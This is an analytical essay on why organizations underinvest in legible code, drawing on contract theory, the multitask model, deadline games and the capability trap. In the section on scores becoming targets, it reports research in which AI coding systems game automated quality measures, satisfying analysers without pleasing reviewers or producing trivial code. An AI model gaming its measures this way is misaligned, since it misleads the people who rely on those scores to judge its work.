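A developer at a software company may care more about a promotion than about the share price. In *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018), former Google engineer Michael Lynch wrote that he had spent much of his time repairing an old data system and writing tests for it. He found it hard to prove the value of that work to a promotion committee whose members did not know him. After the committee turned him down, he began to choose tasks by how they would look in his next application. He wrote that he no longer considered whether his team could maintain his code for the next five years, only whether it would last until his promotion.

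His account describes the incentive clearly, but it comes from one person who was unhappy enough to leave. Ghanbari and colleagues' survey gives broader support, since developers said their companies did too little to reward dealing with debt, but these answers were also impressions. Together, this is weak evidence for a claim about promotion systems in general. A proper test would use a company's records to compare the promotion rates of engineers who launched products with those of engineers of the same grade and ability who maintained existing ones.

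Even a modest incentive could change the decision. The author with an average stay of 24 months expects to gain eight days from making the module legible. Suppose a promotion would raise the author's pay by 20% for two years, which is worth about 100 days' pay, and the author values a day of saved work as much as a day's pay. The author then does better to skip the work if launching ten days sooner raises the chance of promotion by more than eight percentage points. The promotion may also move the author to another team, leaving someone else to maintain the module.

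## When one person writes the code and another maintains it

Someone other than the author often maintains a module, even while the author still works for the organization. A company may have a separate support team, pass finished code to a contractor, or give each repair to whoever is free. The author then does all the work of making the code legible but gets only part of the benefit. Economists call the rest of the benefit an externality, an effect of a decision on people who have no part in making it.

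One textbook solution to an externality, such as a factory polluting its neighbours' river, is for a single owner to buy both properties. Inside a firm, the author and the maintainer already work for the same owner. The problem remains because the author, not the owner, chooses the code's names and structure but doesn't share the owner's gain from legible code.

### The author's share of the upkeep

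Suppose the author does a fraction f of the module's upkeep. If making the code legible costs C, and someone who does all the upkeep would expect to save S, the author expects to save f × S. The author therefore expects a net gain only when f is greater than C/S.

For an author who stays the average 24 months, S is 18 days. An author who does 30% of the upkeep therefore recovers about 5.4 of the ten days the work takes, and so doesn't do it. To break even, the author would have to do about 55% of the upkeep.

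| Author's share of upkeep | Days recovered, staying all 36 months | The same, discounted at 10% a year | Days recovered, average stay of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.0 | 31.2 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 27.0 | 23.4 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 15.6 | 9.0 |
| 30% | 10.8 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

An author who does all the upkeep would still invest in legibility with either a 10% discount rate or a two-year stay. But an author who stays two years and shares the upkeep equally with one colleague recovers only nine days and refuses. Sharing the upkeep is enough by itself to make a patient author who is certain to stay three years refuse only if the author's share is below about 28%. The effects multiply because each cause removes a fraction of the benefit that the others leave.

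### Building and running under separate contracts

Economists have studied the same problem in public buildings. A government can hire one firm to build a prison and another to run it, or it can "bundle" the two jobs in a single contract. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, modelled a builder who can make two investments that no contract can specify. The first, i, makes the prison both better and cheaper to run, as a pleasant, airy building might. The second, e, makes it cheaper to run but worse. Hart's example is an electric fence that lets the operator hire fewer guards but isn't what the government had in mind. With g, h, b and c standing for the sizes of these effects:

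Benefit to society = B₀ + g(i) − b(e)

Running cost = C₀ − h(i) − c(e)

Under separate contracts, the builder receives a fixed price P₀ and keeps P₀ − i − e, so it spends nothing on either investment and builds the cheapest prison the contract allows. The government later pays the operator more as a result, but the builder doesn't bear that cost.

Under a single contract, the builder also bears the running cost, so it spends on i until the last pound saves a pound of running cost, or h′(i) = 1. This is an improvement, but the amount is still too low because the builder ignores the benefit to everyone else. The ideal amount satisfies g′(i) + h′(i) = 1. The builder now also spends on e, although the ideal amount is zero.

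Hart concludes that separate contracts work well when the government can describe the building precisely but not the service, and that bundling works well in the opposite case. He suggests the model might also apply to a private buyer choosing between a general contractor and separate specialists. Software fits the second case fairly well, because an organization can measure how often a service fails and how quickly it responds but would struggle to specify clear code in a contract.

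Iossa and Martimort (2008), in *The Simple Micro-Economics of Public-Private Partnerships*, used a version in which the builder can bear any share of the running cost. Each unit of quality-improving effort, a, lowers that cost by δ and benefits users by b, while the effort itself costs a²/2. The ideal effort is b + δ. A builder who bears a share β of the running cost chooses:

a = βδ

If users don't notice legibility, b is zero, and an author who bears 30% of the upkeep makes 30% of the ideal effort. The result in the shared example is harsher because it treats the ten days as a single block. Real authors can do part of the work, and in this model the first hours are the least burdensome, so separating writing from maintenance would tend to produce half-legible code more often than completely neglected code.

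The formula also shows that hiring one supplier to write and maintain a system encourages clear code only if the supplier bears some of the cost of upkeep. If it bills the client for every hour of upkeep, it bears none of that cost and β is zero. A fixed price for several years of upkeep makes β one. A team inside a company likewise has less reason to write clear code if the company gives it extra staff whenever its upkeep grows.

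Another option is to keep the jobs separate and pay the builder a bonus if running costs are low. Iossa and Martimort show why this is a weak substitute. Running costs depend on many things besides the builder's work, so the bonus depends partly on luck, and a cautious builder wants extra pay for the risk. When quality has only a small effect on costs, even the best bonus produces very little effort. They also note that the client may collude with the operator to credit the operator with the builder's savings. A maintainer who finishes early because the code was clear could likewise attribute the time saved to their own skill.

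### When running costs push the other way

Legibility lowers the cost of maintaining a system, but other good features raise it. Iossa and Martimort give the example of a hospital built with new materials that improve light and air, and perhaps patients' recovery, but cost more to maintain. In software, support for old devices or screen readers similarly helps users but adds to maintenance costs. A team that must maintain what it builds therefore has a reason to leave such features out.

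In the 2002 version of Bennett and Iossa's *Building and Managing Facilities for Public Services*, having one contractor build and manage a facility (bundling) is always best when better building makes management cheaper. Separate contractors tend to be better when better building makes management more expensive. Martimort and Pouyet's *Build It or Not* (2006) found the same pattern even when contracts can cover everything that matters, so the result doesn't depend on Hart's assumption that some investments can't be specified in a contract.

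### What landlords leave out

Researchers have measured split incentives directly in housing, where a landlord usually pays for insulation and the tenant pays the heating bill. *Split Incentives in Residential Energy Consumption* (Gillingham, Harding and Rapson, 2011) used a 2003 survey of about 21,000 Californian households. Homes whose owners lived in them and paid for heating were roughly 20% more likely than other comparable homes to have attic insulation, and 13% more likely to have insulation in the outside walls, although the second result was statistically weaker.

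The energy at stake was much smaller. Using assumptions meant to be generous, Gillingham and colleagues calculated that removing the insulation problem would save a renter with gas heating about 605 cubic feet of gas a year, less than 2% of average household use.

Renters and owners differ in ways that a survey can't fully account for. In *Split incentives and energy efficiency investment*, Aydin, Eichholtz and colleagues (2026) therefore followed Dutch households that went from renting a home to owning the same one, using data on 3.8 million homes. Gas use fell by about 2% on average and by as much as 5% after nine years. The slow decline is consistent with new owners gradually improving their homes.

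Electricity use did not change, which Aydin and colleagues attribute to tenants' control over their own appliances. In the United States, where landlords often supply the appliances, *Evaluating the Slow Adoption of Energy Efficient Investments* (Davis, 2010) found that renters were significantly less likely than comparable owners to have efficient refrigerators, clothes washers and dishwashers. The difference between the two results fits the theory, because incentives are split only where one party chooses the equipment and another pays to run it.

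The gap in Germany is also small. In *Split-incentives in energy efficiency investments*, Singhal, Sommer and colleagues (2025) compared the energy ratings of flats advertised for rent and for sale between 2019 and 2021. Rented flats were on average up to 6% less efficient, and in most cases the difference cost a tenant no more than about €25 a year. Among the reasons they suggest is that many buildings contain both tenants and owner-occupiers, and all the flats' owners vote on improvements and share the cost. Another possibility is that German homeowners are also reluctant to renovate. In that case the small gap would not show that landlords invest enough, because something other than split incentives would be holding back all owners.

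These figures show that split incentives change what people buy, but we can't use them to measure the effect in software. Landlords can recover some of their costs through higher rents or a better sale price, and German landlords must state a building's energy rating when they advertise a flat, whereas an author can't charge the maintainer for clear code. On the other hand, a company has more control over its authors than a tenant has over a landlord, because it can order them to write tests.

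### Notes that one person writes and many people read

The split between author and maintainer affects some parts of legibility more than others. Tests help authors immediately because they catch mistakes while the code is still new. Design notes explain what the author already knows, so nearly all their value goes to other people.

Suppose the programmer spends one of the ten days writing notes, and over three years 12 people each save half a day by reading them. The notes take one day to write and save six. But if each reader had to decide alone whether to give up a day for the notes, all 12 would refuse, because each would save only half a day. This problem arises because one person's reading doesn't use the notes up. Economists call something a public good when many people can use it at once and nobody can easily keep them out. People tend to supply too little of such goods when each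 person decides alone.

A maintainer who has just worked out how the module operates could write the notes instead but, like the author, would be spending extra time to benefit the next reader. The maintainer would also have to guess which alternatives the author rejected. The complaints about poorly documented code in Sonar's survey are consistent with organizations writing too few notes, but also with nobody keeping existing notes up to date.

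German flat owners avoid a similar problem by voting on a new roof and splitting the bill. A development team can similarly count a day of writing documentation as part of the project's cost, so that the author doesn't have to make time for it by finishing later than colleagues who write none.

### Being the only person who understands a system

Some programmers may prefer code that others can't follow. Hart describes a related problem in public services, where employees have little reason to develop better ways of working because their employer can use them without paying for them. Similarly, a programmer who writes complete notes gives the employer valuable knowledge and can't ask for anything in return. Withholding that knowledge may make the programmer harder to dismiss and better placed to ask for a raise.

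Even a weak desire for job security can cancel an author's incentive to write legible code. An author who expects to stay two years and do three quarters of the upkeep expects to gain 3.5 days from making the module legible. If losing the job would cost 100 days' pay, that gain disappears once being the only expert lowers the risk of dismissal by 3.5 percentage points.

But the only expert also has to do every repair. Suppose the illegible module needs three days of upkeep a month, all from the author, and the legible one needs two, which the author can share equally with a colleague. Legibility then saves the author two days a month, rather than the one it would save without sharing. That adds up to 36 days over the same average stay, far more than the extra time spent making the module legible. Authors who want to move to other work have good reason to write code that someone else can take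 over, but those who fear for their jobs may see the same prospect as a threat.

Obscure code is poor evidence that its author wanted to become indispensable. An author who does little of the maintenance has little reason to make the code clear, even without that motive. A company could learn more by offering authors time to write notes and a guarantee of their jobs, since those who were only short of time should accept.

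### Making the builders run it

A well-known remedy in the software industry is to give both jobs to the same team. In a 2006 interview with *ACM Queue*, Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, described the company's practice as "you build it, you run it". The developers of a service also operate it and repair it when it fails, often taking turns on call outside working hours. Vogels credited the practice with better services, but this was his judgement of his own company and not a measurement.

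When the same team writes and maintains the code, the team does all the upkeep, but each author does only part of the upkeep on their own module. Suppose six developers write one module each, stay for three years and share the upkeep equally. Making a module legible takes its author ten days and saves each developer six days of upkeep. If all six do this, each spends ten days and saves 36, for a net gain of 26. A developer who skips the work while the other five do it saves 30 days and spends none. That developer gains four days by skipping, while the other five lose 30 days between them.

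The team therefore still needs a rule, but it can enforce one much better than a distant executive can. A colleague who reviews the module will later do a sixth of its upkeep, so they have a reason to object to code that makes no sense. The manager has an even stronger interest, because over an average stay of 24 months, the manager can expect the team to recover 18 days for the ten it spends.

Being on call makes developers notice failures more than confusing code. A failure at three in the morning wakes a developer, while an afternoon spent puzzling over old code looks like ordinary work. The team may respond by adding alarms and automatic restarts, which make a service more reliable but no easier to understand. It may also reduce its workload in ways that make the service worse for users, as in Hart's electric fence example, by refusing unusual requests from customers or removing a feature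 that causes many calls.

### Evidence from bundled contracts

English hospitals offer a large test of bundling. From the 1990s, under the private finance initiative, the government contracted private consortia to build hospitals and then maintain them for 25 to 30 years. *The Impact of Public-Private Partnership on Facility Management Costs* (Podaneva and Monastyrenko, 2024) compared these hospitals with others between 2018 and 2021. After adjusting for differences such as size and age, it found that energy, building maintenance and similar services cost up to 37.1% more at the bundled hospitals.

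A simple reading of the theory would suggest the opposite, but the comparison has weaknesses as a test. The gap was larger at sites with buildings that predated the contract, which the consortium had not designed, and at sites where the consortium had built only part of the hospital. The figures show what the health service paid, which can include a charge for risk. Podaneva and Picard (2023), in *Facility Management Services in UK Hospitals*, use a model to show that a bundled contract makes the builder take account of maintenance, but that this charge can become too high. Podaneva and Monastyrenko add that researchers can rarely compare costs over a building's whole life, which is the comparison that matters most here.

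Bundled contracts have done better at finishing on time. Iossa and Martimort cite a 2003 British Treasury report that 76% of bundled projects did so, compared with 30% of conventional ones. But they also report widespread failures in British contracts for specialized computer systems, and argue that long contracts suit fast-moving sectors badly because users' needs change. A team inside a company avoids much of this rigidity because an executive can change its instructions without renegotiating a contract. The team also has no outside investors who want payment for risk. So the hospital results are a reason to doubt that bundling always lowers costs, but only a weak argument against teams that run their own services.

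### When the module moves to another team

The freedom to change instructions also weakens the remedy, because an executive can reorganize the teams. Suppose the module is equally likely to move to another team in any month, and stays with its first team for 24 months on average. A manager who also expects to stay for 24 months benefits only while both the manager and the module are still with that team. The expected saving falls from 18 days to 10.7, barely more than the time the work takes. A manager who values a day saved next year at 10% less than a day saved today would no longer insist on the work.

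A move has this effect on how a team writes its code only if the team expects it. A reorganization that nobody foresaw comes too late to change how the code was written, though the new team still inherits that code. In a company that reorganizes every year, the people who build a service can reasonably assume that others will soon run it, whatever the official policy is.

An organization can reduce the damage by letting the receiving team refuse a module until its own members can change it safely. The team that wrote the module would then have to make it safe to change or keep maintaining it, which gives that team a reason to write clearly even if it expects to hand the module over. This works only if the receiving team has time to try some real changes before accepting the module, and if the executive is willing to delay the handover when that team refuses.

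## Why managers cannot see, and so do not reward, legible code

A team that tries to change a module before accepting it soon finds out how legible it is, but the manager who decides the author's pay and promotion rarely has such a test. Anyone can see on release day whether a feature works, whereas to learn whether the next developer will understand the code, a manager must either read it closely, which takes time and skill, or wait months to see how maintenance goes. Managers therefore tend to reward features, which gives authors who are short of time a reason to neglect legibility.

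### Paying for one task when there are two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' scores on tests of basic skills. Critics expect teachers paid this way to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover, and would rather pay a fixed salary.

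For a developer, let t₁ be effort spent on features, which the manager can measure with some error, and t₂ effort spent on legibility, which the manager can't measure at all. The developer receives a salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured feature work. One more unit of effort is worth B₁ to the employer if it goes into features and B₂ if it goes into legibility. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each kind of work becomes more tiring as the developer does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much more tiring one becomes when the developer does more of the other, and it is positive when the two compete for the same hours. The best bonus is then:

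α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The denominator accounts for risk. Measured output depends partly on luck, so a bonus makes pay uncertain, and a developer who dislikes uncertainty (r) wants more compensation when the measurement error (σ²) is larger. Legibility matters mainly in the numerator. Each extra unit of feature work displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of legibility work, and the employer loses B₂ for each unit displaced.

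As an example, let C₁₁ and C₂₂ be 1, C₁₂ be 0.5 and rσ² be one third. Each extra hour on features then displaces half an hour on legibility, and the bottom of the fraction is 1.25. If a unit of feature work is worth $1 to the employer, the best bonus depends on the value of legibility as follows:

| Value of one more unit of legibility work | Best bonus per unit of feature work |
|---|---|
| $0 | $0.80 |
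| $1 | $0.40 |
| $2 | $0 |
| $3 | −$0.40 |

In the last row, the employer would charge developers for the features they finish. Developers could avoid the charge by finishing fewer features, so in practice the employer would pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this can happen even when the employer measures the rewarded task perfectly.

In the shared example, ten days spent on legibility save 36 days of work, so each day is worth 3.6 days' wages. With the costs assumed here, the employer should pay a bonus for features only if a day of feature work is worth more than 1.8 days' wages.

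### Pride in the work

The formula applies only if the developer does some legibility work without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and need incentives only to go further. This assumption hardly matters in a model with one task, but it is essential in a model with two. A developer who took no pride in clear code would write none, whatever the bonus for features, so the employer would lose nothing by paying generously for them. A strong bonus does harm by drawing time away from work that people would otherwise do willingly.

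A bonus for features does the most damage when an hour of either task is equally tiring, because any such bonus then draws all the developer's effort. If the product is worthless without the unmeasured work, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best, even if the developer doesn't mind risk. On a fixed wage, the developer works for as long as the work is pleasant and doesn't care how the hours are split between the tasks, so the employer can ask for the right mix.

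They reach the same conclusion about employees who both produce output and look after an asset whose value nobody can measure. A company's code is such an asset. Their evidence comes from other industries. Among makers of electronic components, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents on commission. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales.

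Most developers earn a salary, but a promotion that depends on launches is in effect a large bonus for features. Even without that incentive, developers on a fixed wage make their code only as legible as they are content to make it. An employer who could see the work would often pay for more legibility.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a bonus for the first cannot draw effort from the second. A company can assign some testing or restructuring to a separate group. It can't easily do the same with names and structure, which the programmer chooses while writing the code. Separating the jobs would also mean that the programmer no longer benefits from making the code easier to maintain.

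### Admitting a delay or hiding it

Tight deadlines can have the same effect as a bonus for features. *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from the operations research society INFORMS, describes developers who were late with software for a new factory. They took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, though not until their own part in the project had become less obvious. They met the deadline, and the software failed a few months later. The shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

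*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), by Robert Austin of Harvard Business School, models how developers respond to deadlines. Two developers work for the same manager, and each has a deadline that is unrealistic with probability p. Neither knows whether the other's deadline is realistic. A developer with a realistic deadline does good work on time. A developer with an unrealistic one can admit the delay or meet the deadline by taking a shortcut that the manager won't notice.

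When one of two developers is late and the other is on time, the late one suffers a career penalty, C. If both are late, neither looks worse than the other. Shortcuts damage the company's reputation, so each developer loses Q₁ if one of them takes a shortcut and Q₂ if both do. C is larger than Q₂, which is larger than Q₁.

Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, tested the model with Q₁ = 2, Q₂ = 3 and C = 4. With those values, a developer facing an unrealistic deadline can expect the following penalties:

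| What the colleague does when a deadline is unrealistic | Chance that a deadline is unrealistic | Penalty for admitting the delay | Penalty for taking a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the delay | 40% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Admits the delay | 90% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Takes a shortcut | 40% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Takes a shortcut | 90% | 5.8 | 2.9 |

If the colleague is honest, admitting a delay costs C only when the colleague's deadline was realistic, which gives an expected penalty of (1−p) × C. A shortcut costs Q₁. Honesty is therefore the better reply when:

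p ≥ 1 − Q₁/C

The threshold here is 50%. Below it, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither developer would change alone) is for both to take shortcuts. At 40%, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Averaged over all tasks, each loses 0.96 points if both are honest and 1.44 if both take shortcuts, but each does better by taking a shortcut when the other is honest. Above 50%, it is also an equilibrium for both to be honest, and both developers do better there than when both take shortcuts.

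### Why extra time can backfire

Managers often add slack to a schedule to prevent shortcuts. In Austin's model, a moderate amount can lead to more shortcuts. If a manager adds enough time to reduce unrealistic deadlines from 60% of tasks to 40%, a late developer is more likely to have a colleague who is on time, so admitting the delay becomes more embarrassing. Shortcuts could rise from none to 40% of all tasks. Further slack would reduce them by making fewer deadlines unrealistic, but only a very generous schedule would eliminate them. Basten and colleagues add that developers may use spare time to work more slowly or to build features nobody asked for.

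Austin concluded that managers can prevent shortcuts by setting very tight deadlines, because being late carries little stigma when almost everyone is late. INFORMS reports that he advises managers to add time to estimates when planning a project but subtract time from them when setting deadlines for developers. The deadlines then serve as ambitious goals that few people regularly meet.

However, tight deadlines do not guarantee honesty, because both developers taking shortcuts remains an equilibrium at every value of p. A manager could instead penalize lateness less. Reducing C from 4 to 3.2 lowers the threshold from 50% to 37.5%, so honesty could last when 40% of deadlines are unrealistic. *A prisoner's dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019), a post on the Shape of Code blog, warns that developers might then ask for more time on every task. It also questions whether the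 model has any practical use, since nobody can estimate its penalties. That is a good reason not to use the model to calculate deadlines, but the danger of moderate slack doesn't depend on exact figures.

The case for tight deadlines is weaker for legibility than for defects that shut down a factory. Customers rarely notice a confusing module, and its costs are spread over years of upkeep, so Q₁ is probably small. If Q₁ were 0.2 instead of 2, at least 95% of deadlines would have to be unrealistic for honesty to last.

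### Testing the model on students

Basten and colleagues ran two experiments at a German university with students who were finishing a software development course. In the first, 48 students played the game in pairs for 24 rounds, then changed partners and played another 24. They earned eight points a round, minus any penalties, and the researchers converted the points into money. In the second, 124 students worked on short web-page tasks for 11 rounds. In both experiments, the probability of an unrealistic deadline stayed the same for each student throughout. The last column of this table divides the published number of shortcuts by the total number of tasks, including those with realistic deadlines.

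| Experiment | Chance that a deadline is unrealistic | Delays admitted when the deadline was unrealistic | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 58% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 56% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 79% | 19% |
| Web-page tasks | 40% | 43% | 26% |
| Web-page tasks | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| Web-page tasks | 70% | 63% | 27% |
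| Web-page tasks | 90% | 60% | 36% |

Students admitted delays more often when unrealistic deadlines were common, as Austin predicted, but there was no sudden change at 50%. In the first experiment, nearly all the pairs facing a 90% chance of an unrealistic deadline were honest after they changed partners. The second experiment supports the theory much less. Honesty rose too little to make up for the larger number of unrealistic deadlines, so the students with the tightest schedule took the most shortcuts overall.

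The statistical evidence is also weaker in the second experiment. The researchers found a clear relationship when they counted every decision separately, but each student made many decisions. When they compared pairs instead, the trend was not significant (p = 0.17). They still conclude that time pressure can be "software engineering's best friend", though they acknowledge that a company could hardly work with 90% of its deadlines unrealistic. They think the model fits less well where developers estimate their own tasks and discuss them daily.

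### Google's 117 metrics

All of this assumes that managers can't see what authors leave out. Google has tried to measure it by asking its engineers, in a quarterly survey since 2018, how much unnecessary complexity and technical debt hinder them. Jaspan and Green explain that the survey reaches a third of engineers each quarter and about a third of those reply, so a team of 100 may produce only nine or ten answers. They also note that the survey detects debt only after it has begun to slow people down.

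Jaspan and Green therefore looked for warning signs in data the company already had. They chose three of their ten categories of debt: degraded code, teams without the necessary expertise, and migrations to newer technology that were needed or under way. They tested 117 metrics in all. For example, they expected many "TODO" notes to indicate degraded code, and a large share of code written by people who had left to indicate missing expertise.

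No single metric predicted what engineers reported. Linear models explained less than 1% of the variation in their answers. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and can detect more complicated patterns, did better. Over 80% of the problems the forests flagged were real by the engineers' account, but they found only 10 to 25% of the problems engineers reported. A manager could use such a list to choose where to start repairs, but could conclude little about the code quality of a team that wasn't on it.

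Better metrics may exist, since the study used only available data and covered three kinds of debt. Jaspan and Green also offer a deeper explanation, which is that engineers who call something debt are comparing the system with a better version that nobody has built. A confusing structure, for example, looks like a fault only to someone who can think of a simpler one.

Google continued to rely on its engineers' judgement. It added survey questions about whether teams had taken on debt deliberately, whether that had been the right decision, how much they had spent reducing it and how well they managed it. A group of volunteers and experts wrote guidance, ran courses and described four levels of practice, from teams that only react to problems to teams that make managing debt part of their daily work and follow company-wide standards.

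The share of engineers who felt at least moderately hindered then fell substantially, in the largest change the survey had recorded in five years. Most now say that debt hinders them slightly or not at all. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the programme. But it shows that a company can learn about illegible code by asking the people who work with it. If managers based promotions on the answers, teams might describe their code more favourably.

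### What managers know and what tools miss

*Measure It?* (Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues, 2015) surveyed staff at two multinational companies and a US government research laboratory. Of the 1,831 people who began the survey, 536 answered every question, and 32% of respondents were project leads or managers. Three quarters of those who answered the question agreed that the consequences of technical debt had consumed a painful share of their project's resources, and 79% called lack of awareness a problem. Forty-two percent said that executives and business managers were largely unaware of the debt, and only 10% said their business managers were actively managing it.

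People who care about technical debt were probably more likely to answer the survey. A manager may also know about a problem but decide to spend the money elsewhere. Still, one of the seven engineers Ernst and colleagues interviewed described getting permission for repairs after showing managers how a faulty structure kept raising maintenance costs. In that case, the managers' lack of information had been holding up the work.

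Tools gave people little useful information about technical debt. Half of those who answered a question about which tools they used to analyse it said they used none. The most common tool, at 28%, was the issue tracker, a shared list of tasks and faults that people fill in by hand. Only 16% thought their tools gave enough detail. Interviewees complained about false alarms, and one described "a billion little warnings". Some teams ran a standard report to satisfy management, found the results overwhelming and threw them away.

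A more basic problem was that the tools checked the wrong things. When respondents ranked 14 sources of debt, 54% put bad architecture among their top three. Architecture is the main decisions about how a system's parts fit together, and many of these decisions were years old. A program that checks individual lines or files can miss bad architecture. It can also miss that there is no record of why the builders made those decisions.

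### Grading by machine

Automated grading has improved since then, so managers may no longer need to read code to judge it. CodeHealth, the CodeScene measure mentioned earlier, for example, uses a fixed formula to score each file from 1 to 10. According to *Technical Debt Friction for Maintenance Prioritization* (2026), the score is meant to capture how hard developers find the code to understand. The formula counts "code smells", warning signs such as very long functions or duplicated logic, and accounts for their severity.

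*QUPER-MAn* (2025) cites earlier work by its researchers on 39 commercial projects, which linked CodeHealth scores to defect density and the time developers took to make changes. Borg and colleagues add that CodeScene's threshold for healthy code, a score of 9, has agreed with human judgements of maintainability. But a correlation across files doesn't show that raising a file's score will make it cheaper to maintain, because difficult parts of a system may both score badly and take longer to change.

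Managers could also ask a language model to judge the code. *From Code to Courtroom* (2025) argues that such models could become reliable substitutes for costly human evaluators of software. But *Bias in the Loop* (2026) finds from earlier studies that, although models can match human preferences on average, their judgments change with the choice of model, the type of task and the wording of the request. A manager comparing two developers needs more consistent judgments. In tests for *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), even the leading models, working without further checks, were wrong about more than two-thirds of the quality problems they reported.

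Different scores can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same code. *SWE-CI* (2026) compared code from 20 language models with human solutions to the same problems. Fifteen of the models did better than the humans on Pylint, which mostly checks style and common errors, but all 20 did worse on the maintainability index, an older formula based on length, complexity and comments. A company would therefore reward different work depending on which score it used.

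### When the score becomes the target

A score that describes code fairly well may stop doing so once people benefit from raising it. The clearest evidence comes from AI systems, which researchers can train or instruct to pursue a score directly. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025), half of a model's training reward came from an automated quality score, 30% from passing tests and 20% from correct formatting. With those weights, a program that failed every test but had perfect quality and formatting would earn 0.7, while one that passed every test with perfect formatting but a quality score of 0.3 would earn 0.65.

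*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that systems often game a single automated measure. Some made changes that satisfied the analyser but not human reviewers. Others learned during training to produce trivial code, which contains few faults because it does almost nothing. In Kadam's own experiments, models either revised their code repeatedly in response to an analyser's warnings or used the simpler method of generating several versions and keeping the best. Revision did better only on the analyser's own count of issues. A separate language-model judge gave the revised code lower marks for every model tested, although such judges have the weaknesses described above.

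Feedback from a score can still improve how an agent works. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) compares how an agent restructured 24,620 short programs with and without access to the CodeHealth score. With the score, the agent made fewer superficial edits and more structural changes. The share of programs that still passed their tests and had a higher score rose by 21 to 26 percentage points.

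But the researchers judged success partly by the score the agent was trying to raise. The guided agent also introduced new smells involving dependencies between parts of the code, and its failures were more often due to wrong program results. On the worst code, guidance reduced the success rate. The agent couldn't see the tests, so the experiment fairly represents work on poorly tested systems, though the programs were competition entries, not commercial software. Borg also works for CodeScene.

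People may game a score less relentlessly than a model in training does, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument still applies to them. A score measures only part of legibility. In the shared example, suppose five of the ten days go to shortening functions and removing duplication, which the score measures, and save 12 days of upkeep. The other five go to writing design notes and choosing good names, which it doesn't measure, and save 24. An author who works only for the score does just the first five days' work, so the organization gains only seven days.

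That is better than nothing if authors previously did no legibility work, but much worse than the 26 days the organization would gain from authors who did all ten days' work out of pride. A company can reduce the risk by using scores to choose which code an experienced developer should read, and basing promotions on that developer's opinion rather than on the scores. It then has to give the developer time to read the code, which also takes time away from features.

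## How pressure for output crowds out improvement

A manager who knows that the code is hard to read still has to find time to improve it. When a team is behind schedule, that time can only come from work on features, so the team postpones the improvement and falls further behind because the code is slow to change. The causes discussed so far distort one decision at a time, but here each decision makes the next one harder. As a result, a team can end up writing obscure code even if everyone involved wants clear code.

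*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) called this the capability trap. It drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including chemicals, cars and telecommunications.

### Working harder and working smarter

An organization's output depends on how long people work and on how much each hour of work produces. Repenning and Sterman call the second factor capability and treat it as a stock, a quantity that builds up and drains away over time. Training, maintenance and better methods add to it, while wear, staff turnover and changing requirements reduce it. Because capability changes slowly, people hardly notice when the additions stop.

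When output falls short of its target, managers can press people to work longer and faster, which closes the gap at once but only while the extra effort lasts. They can instead invest in capability, which makes every later hour more productive but may take months or years to do so.

The two responses take time from the same hours. Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, they can do more work only by taking shortcuts, such as skipping maintenance or training. Output rises at first because capability hasn't fallen yet. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a software engineer who skips documentation to finish on time, and faces the full consequences only weeks or months later, when she returns to fix bugs. As capability declines, the gap reopens, and people spend even less time on improvement to close it.

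The same loop can also work in an organization's favour, since better methods free up time for more improvement. But Landry and Sterman point out in *The Capability Trap* that this direction is less likely. Extra work automatically takes time from improvement, while the time improvement saves goes into further improvement only if managers don't use it to cut staff or raise targets.

### A three-month rush

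Suppose a team of five developers has 100 working days a month. It spends 80 on features and 20 on improvement, meaning tests, notes and clearer structure. A day of feature work produces one unit of output at first. Without improvement, new changes and departing staff would reduce that by 5% a month, and 20 days of improvement exactly make up the loss. If I is the number of days spent on improvement and K is the output of one feature day:

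Output = (100 − I) × K

K next month = 0.95 × K + 0.0025 × I

To meet a deadline, an executive asks for 90 units a month for three months, then goes back to asking for 80. The team does as much feature work as the target requires and uses any remaining days for improvement.

| Month | Target | Days on features | Days on improvement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
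| 2 | 90 | 92 | 8 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 4 | 80 | 88 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 89 | 11 | 80 |
| 6 | 80 | 91 | 9 | 80 |
| 7 | 80 | 94 | 6 | 80 |
| 8 | 80 | 97 | 3 | 80 |
| 9 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 79.5 |
| 10 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 75.5 |
| 11 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 71.8 |
| 12 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 68.2 |

The rush produces 30 extra units. For the next five months the team meets its old target and the executive sees nothing wrong, although the time left for improvement is running out. By the end of month 13, the team has lost more than it gained. This happens even though nobody in the example procrastinates or discounts the future, because the developers meet each month's target before they spend time on improvement.

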